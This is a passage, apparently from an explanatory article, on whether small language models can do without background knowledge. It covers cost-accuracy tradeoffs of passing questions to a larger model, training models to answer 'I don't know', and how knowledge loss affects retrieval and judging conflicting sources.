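| | Right answers | Cost, if the larger model costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 400 | 1,000 |
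| Small model, with 540 questions passed on | 712 | 11,800 |
| Larger model alone | 800 | 20,000 |

The combination costs 41% less than the larger model alone and gives 88 fewer right answers. But 180 of the 460 answers that come from the small model are wrong, and these are its most confident wrong answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but cost more. If the small model has very little knowledge of a subject, the program has to pass nearly every question to the larger model.

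Passing a question to the larger model only when the small model writes "I don't know" would work much less well. On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5 9B gave far more wrong answers than refusals, so most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly would never reach the larger model.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer more often. Cohen and colleagues trained each model on half of the examples, then found the questions in the other half that it got wrong. They changed the target answer for those questions to "I don't know the answer" and trained the model again. After this training, an average of 53% of the answers that the standard models attempted on the LAMA facts were correct, compared with 74% for the knowledgeless models.

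Passing questions to a larger model also removes one of the main reasons for using a small one. At the Lausanne hospital, regulations forbid sending patient records to an external service, and the computers cannot comfortably run a much larger model.

### Can a good reader do without background knowledge?

One view is that small models suffice when the task is narrow and someone else supplies the facts. Google's defence of Gemma as a tool for developers to customise relies on this view. The planted dinosaur example supports it. So do the hospital translations, since clinicians were satisfied with Llama 3.1 8B's work on every criterion and found invented content in only one of 20 translations. The knowledgeless models also support it, because they read better than their twins while knowing almost nothing about particular people or places.

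The opposing view is that a model needs background knowledge to look things up well. For example, a person might ask when "the bridge by the old cattle market" opened. A model that knows the town can search for "Jubilee Bridge", while one that doesn't has to search twice or will find irrelevant pages about cattle. The retrieval experiments hardly test this, because most trivia questions already contain the words needed to find the answer. On such questions, missing facts did no harm. Cohen and colleagues found that dense retrievers built from knowledgeless models found the right passage for Natural Questions 75% of the time, compared with 71% for those built from standard models.

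The knowledgeless models had also lost only facts about named people and places. Their training text still described how people behave and what happens to objects, and they outscored their twins on PIQA, the test of practical tasks. PIQA is a weak test because models can guess many answers without seeing the question, but nothing suggests that these models had lost their everyday knowledge. Their success therefore shows that a model can read without facts about named people and places, but not that it could spot an immune reaction in a discharge letter without knowing what one looks like.

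Missing knowledge may do the most damage when a model has to judge its sources. As Jin and colleagues pruned their models, the models lost facts well before they lost the ability to repeat a passage they were given. This is a concern for retrieval, because a pruned model can still repeat a false passage after losing the facts that might have helped it recognize the error.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the documents. The hospital's models worked from a patient's records, so they seldom had to choose between conflicting sources. A web search for the Jubilee Bridge might return a local history page that dates the bridge to 1935 and a travel site that dates it to 1953. A model that has stored the year, or the fact that the bridge was named after George V's silver jubilee, has a basis for choosing 1935.
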